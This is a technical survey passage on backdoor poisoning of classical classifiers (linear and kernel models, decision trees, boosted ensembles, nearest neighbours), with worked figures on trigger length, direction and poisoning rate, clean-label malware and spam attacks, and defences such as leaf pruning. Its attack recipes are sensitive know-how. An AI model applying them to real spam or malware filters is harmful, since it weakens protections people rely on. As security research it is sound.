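A direct calculation narrows this range. The triggered inputs are a distance r from their clean originals, and an ideal learner puts the boundary roughly halfway between them. The share of inputs on the wrong side then falls roughly as exp(−r²/8σ²). Setting this equal to n^(−γ) gives

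r² = 8σ²γ ln n

With two features, γ is about ½ for standard kernel and nearest-neighbour methods. For 10,000 examples, the formula gives a trigger length of 6.1 standard deviations, while the constants in the proof give 3.0 and 12.1. For a million examples, the formula gives 7.4, so the required length grows very slowly with the number of examples.

In an unused direction, q is zero for every trigger length because no clean input differs from its class average in that direction, so a trigger of any length succeeds under this definition. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why invisible triggers work on images, whose pixels are so redundant that the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

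However, a short trigger can make R large, because the learner has to switch from the clean answer to 0 within a distance r. A method that averages over nearby training examples can do this only if it averages over a distance smaller than r. The theorem assumes that R eventually falls as fast as the clean model's risk, but this may take an enormous dataset if r is 0.01.

### A simulation in two dimensions

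Wang and colleagues tested the theory on two normal distributions in the plane. Class 1 was centred at (−3, 0) and class 0, the target, at (3, 0). The variance was 3 horizontally and ½ vertically. They used 100 training examples with 20% poisoning, and triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line from class 0 to class 1: 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°.

The learner was a kernel smoother, which predicts an average of the training labels that gives nearby examples more weight, with the kernel width set by cross-validation. Over 20 runs with 1,000 test inputs each, longer triggers reduced the errors on both clean and triggered inputs. The trigger's angle affected the error much more on triggered inputs than on clean ones, and the error on triggered inputs was lowest at 90°.

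The next table shows results calculated for the 90° trigger, assuming an ideal learner with unlimited data and ignoring the small overlap between the two clean classes.

| Trigger length | In standard deviations | Attack success rate | Clean class 1 inputs lost to class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 39% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 96% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 7.1 | 99.96% | 0.01% |

The upper bound is much more pessimistic. At length 5, q is still 0.077, so the bound on the triggered risk is at least 0.77, although squared error can't exceed 1 here. The bound is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for predicting a success rate.

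The simulation also can't show that low variance makes 90° the best angle, because the vertical direction is also the only one tested that is unrelated to the class. At 180° the trigger pushes class 1 inputs towards class 0, the target class. With a trigger of length 5, a clean model with its boundary halfway between the classes would already assign about 88% of triggered class 1 inputs to class 0.

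At 0° the trigger pushes inputs the other way, so triggered class 0 inputs land among clean class 1 inputs. Wang and colleagues count mistakes on these inputs as failures, whereas the attack success rate leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Their upper bound doesn't cover this case, because it would apply only with a trigger of length 24 at 0° and 17 at 45°.

### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

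Flynn and colleagues study regularised linear models when the number of features is proportional to the number of training examples. They extend Granziol and Flynn's analysis of ridge regression to correlated features and other losses.

The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means −μ and +μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes a share p of the training set, all from the −1 class, adds a trigger of length r in the direction v to each point, and changes the labels to +1. The trigger is nearly perpendicular to μ, as a random direction in many dimensions would be. Training minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖².

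The quantity that matters for the attack is w·v, the model's weight along the trigger, which Flynn and colleagues call the trigger alignment. For squared loss, its expected value is approximately

w·v = ar / (b + dr²)

with

a = pG(1 + 2(1 − p)M)

b = 1 + M

d = pG(1 + (1 − p)M)

G and M describe how easily the model can use the trigger direction and the class difference:

G = τ v·(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v

M = τ μ·(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ

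Here I is the identity matrix. The factor τ corrects for the limited number of examples per feature and is close to 1 when examples greatly outnumber features. It doesn't depend on the trigger's length.

When r is small, the weight rises in proportion to r. When r is large, the r² in the denominator takes over and the weight falls as 1/r. The peak is at

r = √(b/d)

If G and M are both 1, this is √(2/(p(2 − p))), which is about 4.5 at 5% poisoning and 2.4 at 20%. G is 1 if, for example, τ is close to 1 and the variance along the trigger plus λ equals 1.

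The one-direction hinge-loss example also peaked because a long trigger needs only a small weight to fit the poisoned examples. For logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak still occurs at some finite length, and that far beyond it the weight falls at least as fast as a multiple of (ln r)/r. Their general theorem requires a strictly convex loss, so it doesn't formally cover the hinge loss of an SVM.

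Adding more poison can also reduce the weight along the trigger. With G = M = 1 and 20% poisoning, this happens when the trigger's length r is above about 10.5, but the effect is small because the weight at such lengths depends mostly on r.

### Keeping the test trigger fixed

The worked example below shows how the two theories fit together, using the formula with 5% poisoning and G = M = 1. The margin is measured for the average clean input from the −1 class. The trigger flips that input's predicted class if the shift is larger than the margin.

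| Training trigger length | Weight along trigger | Margin | Shift, test trigger of length 3 | Shift, test trigger same as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 1.41 |

With a test trigger of length 3, the attack flips the average input only in the middle row. If the attacker uses the same trigger at test time as in training, the shift is

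ar² / (b + dr²)

which keeps rising with r. The average triggered score rises too, and approaches the attacker's label of +1. This is the setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, and Cinà and colleagues also enlarged both triggers together.

Which theory applies depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who can write any values into the input at test time does best with a long trigger in both training and testing. One who has to put a small sticker on a road sign can't enlarge the test trigger, but can still choose the training trigger freely. In the worked example, this second attacker does best by training with a trigger about one and a half times as long as the test trigger.

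The same distinction explains why the single-sample theorem of Peinemann and colleagues sets a minimum length for the poisoned point but no maximum. Their test-time patch is a multiple of that point, so the patch grows as the point gets longer.

For a linear model, the training trigger length that gives the largest weight is the same for every test trigger. Neural networks appear to be more complicated. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a ResNet-18 image network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a single trigger opacity. At the worst test opacity, the attack success rate was at most 10.6%, whichever training opacity was used. Mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1 in the training data raised the worst-case rate to 92.8%.

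### Why clean accuracy rises

Both theories predict that a longer training trigger harms clean accuracy less. With a trigger of length zero, the attacker has only mislabelled some of the data, and the mislabelled examples pull the model's weights away from the true difference between the classes. A long trigger gives the model another way to fit those examples. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for losses such as logistic loss and with far more examples than features, the weights return to what the clean examples alone would produce as the trigger length r goes to infinity.

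In the table, the margin rises from 0.45 to 0.49. A larger margin can improve accuracy because it does not increase all parts of the scores in proportion. The weights also contain random noise from the limited training set, and this noise does not grow with the margin. Flynn and colleagues calculate that the noise causes about 20% of the variance of the scores in their CIFAR-10 experiment, which has 0.32 features per training example.

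The gain in accuracy can be small. In a rough calculation with that noise share and the worked example's margins, lengthening the trigger from zero to infinity raises accuracy from 80% to about 80.3%.

### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regression on the pixels of about 9,600 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. They poisoned 5% of the training set by adding a 2×2 patch to the top left corner of airplane images and labelling them as automobiles. They varied the length of the training trigger from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test trigger at 0.5, which changes each of the 12 colour values in the patch by about 37 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

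Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose steadily with the length of the training trigger, while attack success rose to a peak and then declined. These results closely followed the theoretical predictions. They also matched a second experiment on synthetic, normally distributed data with the same mean and covariance as the photographs, so the normal approximation seems to work well for this task.

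A ResNet-18 showed the same two patterns with the same trigger and poisoning rate. The theorems don't apply to this network, which is far from linear. Flynn and colleagues present the result as evidence that the effects hold more generally than they proved.

Wang and colleagues' image experiments used the same trigger in training and at test time. They poisoned 5% of the data with a small square in the corner. As they raised the square's pixel value from 1 to 30 out of 255, a ResNet's accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images, measured against the attacker's label, rose from 51% to 99%, and its clean accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. On MNIST, accuracy on triggered images rose from 72% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 99%. Both theories predict these increases, but a clean accuracy of 82% on MNIST is surprisingly low for 5% poisoning, so something else may have gone wrong in training with the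 faintest triggers.

### Why low-variance directions help

Both theories imply that the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least, which is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. In Wang and colleagues' theory, low variance along the trigger reduces the overlap. In Flynn and colleagues' theory, it increases G, and a larger G always increases the weight along the trigger.

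Flynn and colleagues checked this with ridge regression on artificial data with 300 features and 5,000 examples, at 20% poisoning. Under their formula with these settings, raising the variance along the trigger from 0.2 to 1.8 lowers the highest possible weight from about 0.32 to 0.18 and raises the training length needed to reach it from about 2.0 to 3.5.

The advantage of an unused direction also depends on regularisation. When τ is close to 1, G is 1/(λ + variance). With λ = 0.5, G is 2 in an unused direction, where the variance is 0, and 0.67 where the variance is 1. With λ = 10, the two values are 0.10 and 0.09, so the direction hardly matters.

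Flynn and colleagues tried 20 eigenvectors of the CIFAR-10 covariance as triggers on the ResNet-18, each scaled to length 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best along the low-variance eigenvectors. This is better evidence for the rule than the two-dimensional simulation, because it compares many directions at the same length.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much four existing attacks change each dimension of CIFAR-10 data, relative to that dimension's standard deviation. Three stealthy attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than an ordinary patch did. These measurements show where the attacks place their triggers, but they don't isolate the effect of direction on success.

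An attacker who wants to use the rule has to know the covariance of the data or estimate it from a similar dataset. The attacker would also need to know how the victim scales the features before training, because the direction of least variance depends on the units. For example, recording a price in dollars instead of cents divides its variance by 10,000 and can make it the direction of least variance, although the information is the same.

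### What the theorems leave out

A trigger of a few standard deviations can lie outside normally distributed clean data because normal distributions have thin tails. Many real features, such as word counts, have heavier tails. By the same argument, if the tail falls exponentially, the trigger's length must be proportional to ln n instead of √(ln n), and if the tail falls as a power of the distance, the length must grow as a power of n.

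Wang and colleagues also assume that the density of each class falls steadily in every direction away from its average. Data with several clusters can violate this, and a longer trigger might then move an input out of one cluster and into another. Pixels and categorical features can take only certain values, so an attacker may not be able to lengthen the trigger at all.

Their definition of success ignores constant factors. If the clean model's risk is 1% and the poisoned model's is 10%, and both fall at the same rate, the attack counts as successful. The standard is also low when the clean model learns slowly. With 100 features, the usual guarantee for kernel methods improves by only about 9% between 100 and 10,000 examples. The earlier formula then requires a trigger of 1.2 standard deviations. With that trigger and 20% poisoning, even an ideal learner would give the attacker's label to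 only about 29% of triggered inputs.

The risk bounds hold for any learner, but they are informative only if R becomes small. A linear classifier may be unable to represent the best predictions for the poisoned mixture, and a strongly regularised SVM may not learn them. Flynn and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing the trained linear model, but their analysis covers only two classes and a trigger nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes.

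Wang and colleagues keep the poisoning rate fixed as the dataset grows, whereas Manoj and Blum's attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a poisoning rate that approaches zero. They conjecture that this depends on the clean data and the learning method, and that for nearest-neighbour classifiers it may depend on how the number of neighbours compares with the poisoning rate.

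## Backdoors in decision trees, boosted ensembles and nearest neighbours

The length of a trigger matters a great deal in a linear or kernel model but very little in a decision tree. A tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether an email has more than three links. The results determine which leaf the input reaches, and the tree assigns it the most common label among the training examples in that leaf.

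Training builds the tree from the top down. At each node, the algorithm tries thresholds on every feature and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. For two classes, a common measure is the Gini impurity,

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group with a positive label. A pure group has an impurity of 0, and an even mixture has 0.5. The gain of a split is the impurity before it minus the average impurity of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes.

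### One threshold can isolate the poison

For example, a training set of 1,000 emails might have 500 legitimate ones labelled +1, 490 spam messages labelled −1, and 10 spam messages that contain the trigger but are labelled +1. One feature separates all spam from all legitimate mail. Another equals 1 in triggered emails and 0 in the rest.

| Node | Split on | Resulting groups | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
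| Root | Class feature | 500 positive; 490 negative and 10 positive | 0.480 |
| Root | Trigger feature | 10 positive; 500 positive and 490 negative | 0.005 |
| Spam branch | Trigger feature | 10 positive; 490 negative | 0.039 |

At the root, the class split reduces impurity far more than the trigger split, so it comes first. It sends the 10 planted messages into the spam branch, where they cause all the remaining impurity, and the trigger split then removes that impurity. The finished tree lets through all spam that contains the trigger and classifies emails without the trigger exactly as before.

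Limits on the tree's size can block the second split. A tree with a maximum depth of 1 stops after the class split. A minimum leaf size of 11 has the same effect, because only 10 emails have the trigger. Those 10 emails stay in a leaf with 490 ordinary spam messages, and that leaf is labelled "spam".

A minimum leaf size is less of an obstacle if the trigger is an unusually high value of a feature that also varies in clean mail. Training can then lower the split threshold until enough clean spam falls in the same leaf as the planted messages. With a minimum of 15, the leaf holds 10 planted messages and 5 clean ones, so the planted messages are still the majority. With a minimum of 25, the leaf holds 15 clean messages, which outnumber the planted ones.

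Real classes usually take many splits to separate, which scatters the planted messages across branches. Suppose the tree first divides the spam evenly among eight branches, and each planted message lands in one of them at random. With 10 planted messages, about 74% of the branches get at least one on average. If a leaf can hold a single example, the tree can add a trigger split in each of those branches, and about 74% of triggered spam gets past the filter. If a leaf must hold at least five examples, a branch needs five planted messages for a trigger split. The expected success rate then drops to 0.4%, and the attacker needs about 50 planted messages to raise it to 77%.

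A backdoor in a tree is an explicit rule, so an attacker with access to the saved model can also write it in by hand. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a tool that can insert a backdoor either by adding training examples step by step or by editing the stored tree directly.

### Order matters, not size

A decision tree's splits depend only on the order of a feature's values. If a feature is 0 in all clean emails, planting the value 0.01 produces the same groups and the same gains as planting 1,000. A larger training trigger doesn't get a smaller weight, as it does in a linear model, because trees don't assign weights to features.

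The size of the planted value affects only where the threshold falls. Many implementations put the threshold halfway between the two neighbouring training values. If the clean value is 0 and the planted value is 10, the threshold is 5, and any test trigger above 5 works. The training trigger can therefore be almost twice as large as the test trigger without weakening the attack.

Some boosting software first sorts each feature's values into a limited number of bins to save time. A tree can't separate a trigger from clean values in the same bin, so binning may erase a tiny change to the raw data.

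Trees are also poor at picking up a faint pattern spread over many features. If a trigger raises each of 100 uncorrelated features by a tenth of a standard deviation, no single threshold isolates the planted examples. A linear model can add up the small changes, which amount to one standard deviation along the trigger's direction. However, a tree can use one trigger to swap two classes, which a linear model can't do with an added trigger. The tree does this by splitting on the trigger in each class's branch and assigning opposite labels.

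### What forests and boosting change

Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and each split is chosen using only a random subset of the features. This resampling, called bagging, leaves any given example out of about 37% of the trees. A single planted message reaches the other 63%, and about four in five of those trees would have to learn the trigger for it to decide the forest's vote. With 10 planted messages, practically every tree gets at least one.

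The random choice of features is a bigger obstacle. If each split considers 10 out of 100 features, a one-feature trigger is available at only 10% of the splits. Before the trigger becomes available, the tree may separate the planted messages by other features and fit their labels without learning the trigger. If a trigger covers 10 features, the chance that at least one of them is available at a given split is 67%. This may have helped the white square in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, where the random forest could detect the trigger from any of nine pixels.

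Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, give the formulas for classification. In the two-class case, let p be the model's current probability that an example is positive, e its error (the label, 1 or 0, minus p), and h = p(1 − p). The gain of a split is

(Σe)²/Σh on the left + (Σe)²/Σh on the right − (Σe)²/Σh before the split

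The next table applies this to the 1,000 emails, at the start of training and after some trees have made the model 95% confident of each email's true class.

| Stage | Gain of the class split | Gain of the trigger split |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities at 0.5 | 960 | 10 |
| 95% confident of the true class | 34 | 188 |

Once the model fits the clean emails well, their errors are small, while the 10 planted emails have errors of 0.95. The trigger split then has the largest gain, even at the root. A boosted ensemble can therefore learn the backdoor using trees with one split each, although a single one-split tree can't. But an ensemble of one-split trees adds up a separate score for each feature, so, like a linear model, it can't swap two classes with one trigger.

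Lin and colleagues used a backdoor to test a method for adding and deleting training rows without retraining. They trained boosted trees on clean data, then on clean and triggered data together.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 96.2% | 96.3% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Pendigits | 96.1% | 96.4% | 4.0% | 100% |
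| Letter | 93.9% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 100% |
| Covtype | 78.4% | 78.3% | 47.8% | 100% |

These results are easier to interpret than most because they include baselines. On Covtype, the model gave nearly half of the triggered inputs the target label before the attack. Adding the triggered rows to the clean model after training also produced 100% success on all four datasets, and deleting them brought the success rate back to within about 4 percentage points of the clean model's.

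The same experiments suggest why clean accuracy hardly changes. When Lin and colleagues added or deleted a single row, the best split at a node usually stayed the same. When they changed 0.1% to 1% of the data, the best split usually changed, but only to the one previously ranked second.

### Clean-label attacks on malware classifiers

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tested clean-label poisoning because attackers in this field can't choose the labels. Security companies often buy training files from platforms that anyone can upload to, and antivirus programs label the files. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain the trigger, waits for a company to train on them, and then adds the same trigger to malware.

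In the 1,000-email example, correctly labelled poison would have no effect, because both branches would be pure after the class split and the tree would never split on the trigger. Splitting on the trigger helps only at nodes where the classes are still mixed. If a node contains 50 harmless and 50 malicious programs, and 10 of the harmless ones carry the trigger, splitting on it reduces Gini impurity by 0.056. The attacker therefore has to choose a trigger that helps the tree separate the classes at such nodes.

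Severi and colleagues chose the backdoor trigger with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into a contribution from each feature. They picked the features with the largest total contributions, regardless of sign. For each feature, they looked for a value that was common in the data but wasn't strong evidence for either class.

Their main target was a model built with LightGBM, a widely used boosting library. It had 100 trees with 31 leaves each and was trained on 600,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. The table shows the share of malware carrying the trigger that got past the poisoned model, counting only malware that the clean model recognised.

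| Features in trigger | 1,500 planted (0.25%) | 6,000 planted (1%) | 12,000 planted (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 69% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 98.6% throughout. A neural network trained on the same data was more resistant. With 16 features and 1% poisoning, it missed 63% of the triggered malware.

A second strategy builds the trigger from feature values that already occur together in harmless software. It picks the feature that most strongly indicates harmless software, chooses a common value for it that also does so, discards all programs without that value, and repeats these steps on the rest. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real programs contained the resulting combinations. With 8 features and 1% poisoning, this trigger was less effective on LightGBM, succeeding 76% of the time,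 but with 16 features its success rate also exceeded 99.9%.

Severi and colleagues used the second strategy on two other models, with 30 features in each trigger. On a random forest trained on 10,000 PDF files, an average of 79% of triggered malware evaded detection at 1.5% poisoning, though results varied widely between runs at lower poisoning rates. On a linear SVM for Android apps, 57% evaded detection at 2% poisoning. Hinge loss is zero for correctly classified examples beyond the margin, so some of the planted apps presumably fell inside the margin.

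### XGBoost on tabular data

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues mainly studied neural networks but repeated their attacks on XGBoost. They used four large datasets: forest cover types (CovType), simulated particle collisions (HIGGS), loans (LOAN) and astronomical observations (SDSS). The first attack set one feature to a value 10% beyond its normal range and changed the label. The second set the three most important features to their most common values, and the third used an out-of-range value on correctly labelled rows.

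On XGBoost, 10 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset reached an average success rate of 100% over five runs at very low poisoning rates. The exceptions were the first attack on HIGGS, which reached 96% at 1% poisoning, and the clean-label attack on CovType. The success rate of the clean-label attack on CovType increased slowly with the poisoning rate, and the highest figure Pleiter and colleagues give is 83%. The target class in CovType had only 6,075 training rows, so few examples were available to poison.

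Common trigger values worked better on HIGGS than an impossible one, which is odd because a single threshold should isolate an impossible value. This may be because the common values already worked without poisoning. Pleiter and colleagues mention that these values made even a clean neural network trained on HIGGS predict the target class in most cases, but they don't give the same baseline for XGBoost.

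In November 2025, *CatBack* introduced a method for optimising a trigger across both numerical and categorical features. The method converts each category to a number based on how often it occurs, uses gradients to find one vector to add to every row, and converts the result back to table entries. XGBoost provides no gradients, so the attack calculates the trigger on a neural network called TabNet and uses it to poison XGBoost's training data.

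With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack's success rate on XGBoost was 93.6% to 100% across five datasets and all target classes, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The paper compares the attack with two simpler ones at 2% poisoning. One sets a few features to fixed random values within their valid ranges, and the other uses Pleiter and colleagues' trigger made of common values. The attacks differed most on the two smallest datasets.

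| Dataset | Attack | XGBoost | Three neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | Random valid values | 99.98% | 53–88% |
| Adult census | Common values | 18.6% | 2–17% |
| Adult census | CatBack | 99.5% | 93–99.6% |
| Bank marketing | Random valid values | 99.7% | 73–96% |
| Bank marketing | Common values | 99.3% | 24–78% |
| Bank marketing | CatBack | 97.3% | 88–100% |

On the other three datasets, every attack reached at least 99.97% on XGBoost. Optimising the trigger therefore worked no better on XGBoost than using random valid values, although it helped considerably on the neural networks. This fits how trees learn, since a few thresholds can isolate a fixed value, optimised or not.

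When the attacker could see only 10% of the data, the optimised trigger still worked against XGBoost on 95% of inputs for the census data, 83% for the bank data and over 99% for the other three datasets.

Some of the high success rates are weak evidence of a backdoor. The paper counts triggered inputs of every class, including those already in the target class. In the credit-card dataset, 99.8% of transactions are legitimate, so a model without a backdoor could reach the 99.87% success rate for the target "legitimate". The optimisation also favours changes that fool a clean TabNet, and these may partly fool a clean XGBoost model as well. The paper does not report how often this happens.

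*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* used XGBoost as a control trained only on clean data, so its 0% backdoor success rate isn't evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors. The paper gave the poisoned data to models that read labelled examples at prediction time.

### One insurance model that resisted

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, got very different results on two insurance datasets. Their first LightGBM model predicted the cost of health insurance claims from 11,123 training records. They planted a record with a low claim and a particular combination of illness, city and job title. Planting it once halved the model's prediction for that record. They also tested 20 variants that shared the pattern but differed in most other features, and the median prediction for these fell quickly too. The model's overall error did not noticeably change.

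Each leaf had to contain at least 27 records, so in a single tree the planted record would have little influence among 26 others. But in boosting, its influence can add up over many trees. The model's learning rate was 0.225, so if the other 26 records had no remaining errors, one tree would remove 0.225/27, or 0.8%, of the planted record's error. If each tree put the record with different neighbours, 100 trees would remove about 57%. A minimum leaf size is therefore much weaker protection in a large boosted ensemble than in one tree.

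The second model detected fraud in car insurance claims and was far harder to attack. Kühlem and colleagues again planted claims with a chosen pattern, this time labelled as legitimate. Even when the planted claims were identical, they usually needed at least 200 copies to change the model's prediction for that same claim. The most successful pattern included a car make that appeared only three times in the training set. When the planted claims shared only the pattern, the attack did not work reliably on the boosted trees even with 1,000 planted claims.

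The settings probably explain much of the difference. Each leaf in the fraud model needed at least 170 claims, the learning rate was only 0.04, and training weighted each fraudulent claim about 60 times as heavily as a legitimate one. A few fraud cases in a leaf could therefore outweigh many planted claims.

Kühlem and colleagues also varied the complexity of both models. Reducing the maximum number of leaves in the health model from 41 to 25 and then 10 made it more robust. Raising the limit in the fraud model from 52 to 150 made no notable difference, and they suspected that other settings kept the extra leaves from having any effect. Their explanation fits the training setup, since each tree trained on about 36% of the data and, with 170 claims per leaf, had room for only about 33 leaves.

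They then allowed 500 leaves, lowered the minimum leaf size to 20 and used more trees. This fraud model still classified clean claims well, but it was much easier to attack. Because they changed several settings at once, the test can't show which mattered most. The result is consistent with the worked example, in which either the number of splits or the minimum leaf size can block the backdoor.

### Triggers that look real

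An impossible value makes a good trigger for a tree but is easy to notice. Kühlem and colleagues give the example of an insurance customer aged 200. Categories allow even less freedom, because many systems store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and a trigger that adds a second 1 creates an entry that no real customer could have.

Because trees use only the order of a feature's values, the attacker doesn't need an extreme value. A valid value can work just as well if few clean examples share it. A value at the end of a feature's range takes one threshold to isolate, and a value in the middle takes two. A trigger that combines middle values of three features can therefore need six splits, which a shallow tree may not have.

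Combinations of common values are the least conspicuous triggers, but clean rows may contain them too. If 30% of rows have each of three values and the features are independent, 2.7% of clean rows match the trigger. In a dataset with 10,000 clean rows outside the target class, the attacker would need more than 270 planted rows for the target class to outnumber the matching clean rows in a leaf. Pleiter and colleagues checked that no clean row in their datasets matched the trigger. Common values may have failed on the census data because many clean rows contain them. Most people in that data have no capital gains or losses, and many work 40 hours a week.

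The attacker must also be able to produce the trigger at test time. A health insurance applicant can understate their weight a little, but can't easily give a false city or age, because the false statement could invalidate the contract. Kühlem and colleagues therefore point out that a trigger made of features like city or age helps only the people who already fit it. An attacker might need several backdoors to profit much.

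In malware detection, a program must still run after the trigger is added. Severi and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,351 features in the Windows dataset that they could change reliably, partly because many features are hashes and others depend on each other. They tried to add their LightGBM trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in an isolated test environment. The trigger could be added to 75 of the harmless programs, all of which remained harmless. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger added.

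Restricting the attack to the 17 editable features also weakened it. In the runs used to test defences, which kept this restriction and used 1% poisoning, 44% of malware carrying the most effective trigger got past LightGBM. The figure was 17% for the trigger designed to resemble real harmless software.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives each new input the most common label among the k closest training examples, without fitting any weights or thresholds. Severi and colleagues describe a backdoor as a dense area of planted examples that competes with the clean data around it, which is almost literally true for this classifier. A spam message containing the trigger gets through when most of its k nearest neighbours are labelled "not spam".

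The condition has a simple form for an added trigger of length r that is perpendicular to all differences between clean messages. Suppose k is odd, so a majority takes q = (k + 1)/2 votes. Let A be the distance from a new spam message to the q-th nearest planted message, measured before either has the trigger, and let C be its distance to the q-th nearest clean spam message. As with the RBF kernel, the trigger doesn't change the distance to the triggered planted messages, but it increases the distance to clean spam to √(C² + r²). If no legitimate mail is nearby, the attack works when

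A² < C² + r²

Suppose the nearest clean spam messages are at distances 2, 3 and 4, and the nearest planted ones are at distances 4, 5 and 6.

| k | Planted neighbours needed | Trigger must be longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the attacker plants only two messages, the attack fails at k = 5 however long the trigger is, unless legitimate mail provides the third vote. With three planted messages and a very long trigger, every triggered message gets through, however large the clean dataset is. The number of planted examples needed depends on k, not on the poisoning rate. But users often choose a larger k for a larger dataset, and then the attacker has to plant more. The vote count can also be used to prove how many poisoned examples a given prediction can withstand.

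With a shorter trigger, the attacker needs planted messages close to each new spam message, and the number of dimensions makes a large difference. Suppose both clean and planted spam are spread evenly over a region with s dimensions, with f planted messages for every clean one. Then A is about C × f^(−1/s), and the minimum trigger length is about

C √(f^(−2/s) − 1)

| Planted per 100 clean spam messages | Minimum length, 2 dimensions | Minimum length, 20 dimensions |
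|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 × C | 0.76 × C |
| 10 | 3.0 × C | 0.51 × C |

In 20 dimensions, even a sparse set of planted messages is only slightly further away than the clean ones, so a fairly short trigger can offset the extra distance. A larger k increases C and therefore requires a longer trigger.

If the training trigger has length r and the test trigger has length ℓ, the condition becomes

A² − C² < r(2ℓ − r)

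For a fixed test trigger, the right-hand side is largest when r = ℓ. Strengthening the training trigger can therefore weaken the attack here too, and a training trigger more than twice as long as the test trigger fails whenever the planted messages are no closer than the clean ones. Strengthening only the test trigger always helps the attack, unlike with an RBF SVM, because a nearest-neighbour classifier counts k votes even if all k neighbours are far away.

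Clean-label poisoning needs no special preparation for this classifier. Planted newsletters still count as votes even though the classifier would already have labelled them correctly, whereas they may have no effect on an SVM. The newsletters are usually further from spam than planted spam would be, so A is larger and the trigger has to be longer.

With k = 1, the attack can also leave every clean prediction unchanged. If the attacker copies training messages and leaves the originals in place, each planted copy is further from any unmarked input than its original is, so no planted copy can be that input's nearest neighbour.

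Unlike a tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier is sensitive to the scale of each feature. Users often divide every feature by its standard deviation so that features with large values don't dominate the distances. This can help the attacker, because the rarer the trigger is in the training data, the more the division strengthens it. If a feature is 1 in the 1% of examples that carry the trigger and 0 in the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.1, and the division lengthens the trigger from 1 to about 10. At 0.1% poisoning, the length becomes about 32.

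## Detecting and preventing backdoors in classical models

Tuning λ and γ can make a model resist a trigger, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor or prove that none exists. Most methods that attempt either were designed for neural networks. Whether one also works on a classical model depends mainly on what information the method needs.

| Defence | What it needs | Use on classical models |
|---|---|---|
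| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Hidden-layer values | None on raw inputs, but possible if a network supplies the features |
| Neuron pruning | Hidden neurons, clean data | None for SVMs; trees allow leaf pruning |
| Curvature checks, gradient penalties | Gradients with respect to the input | Linear and kernel models |
| Loss trimming, adversarial training | Retraining | Many models |
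| Partial dependence plots | Predictions | Any model |
| Vote-based certificates | Stored examples or retraining | Any model, and simplest for nearest neighbours |

### Defences that read hidden layers

Activation clustering groups training examples by their values in a network's last hidden layer and removes suspicious groups. The spectral signatures method finds the directions in which those values vary most and removes the examples furthest along them. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, tried both on a nearest-neighbour classifier for the Spambase emails. This classifier has no hidden layer, so they used its output instead. With either defence, the classifier correctly labelled only 8% to 10% of the triggered emails that had fooled it when undefended. For a neural network on MNIST, the equivalent figure was 57% to 64% with activation clustering but only about 3% with spectral signatures,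 so a hidden layer doesn't guarantee success.

Computing spectral signatures on raw inputs would miss many good triggers. If 5% of the examples in the target class carry a white 3×3 square in a black corner, the square adds a variance of only 0.05 × 0.95 × 9 = 0.43. The method detects this only if clean images vary less than that in every other direction. It is therefore least likely to examine the low-variance directions that suit an attacker best.

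### Pruning leaves instead of neurons

Neuron pruning removes neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The defender ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data and removes the least active first. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), pruning cut attack success from 99% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

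A defender can prune the leaves of a decision tree, though an SVM has no neurons to prune. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, remove the leaves that clean validation data rarely or never reach. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the tree puts the 10 planted messages in a leaf of their own. No clean email reaches it, so the defender deletes the leaf and the split above it. Triggered spam then ends up in the same leaf as the other spam.

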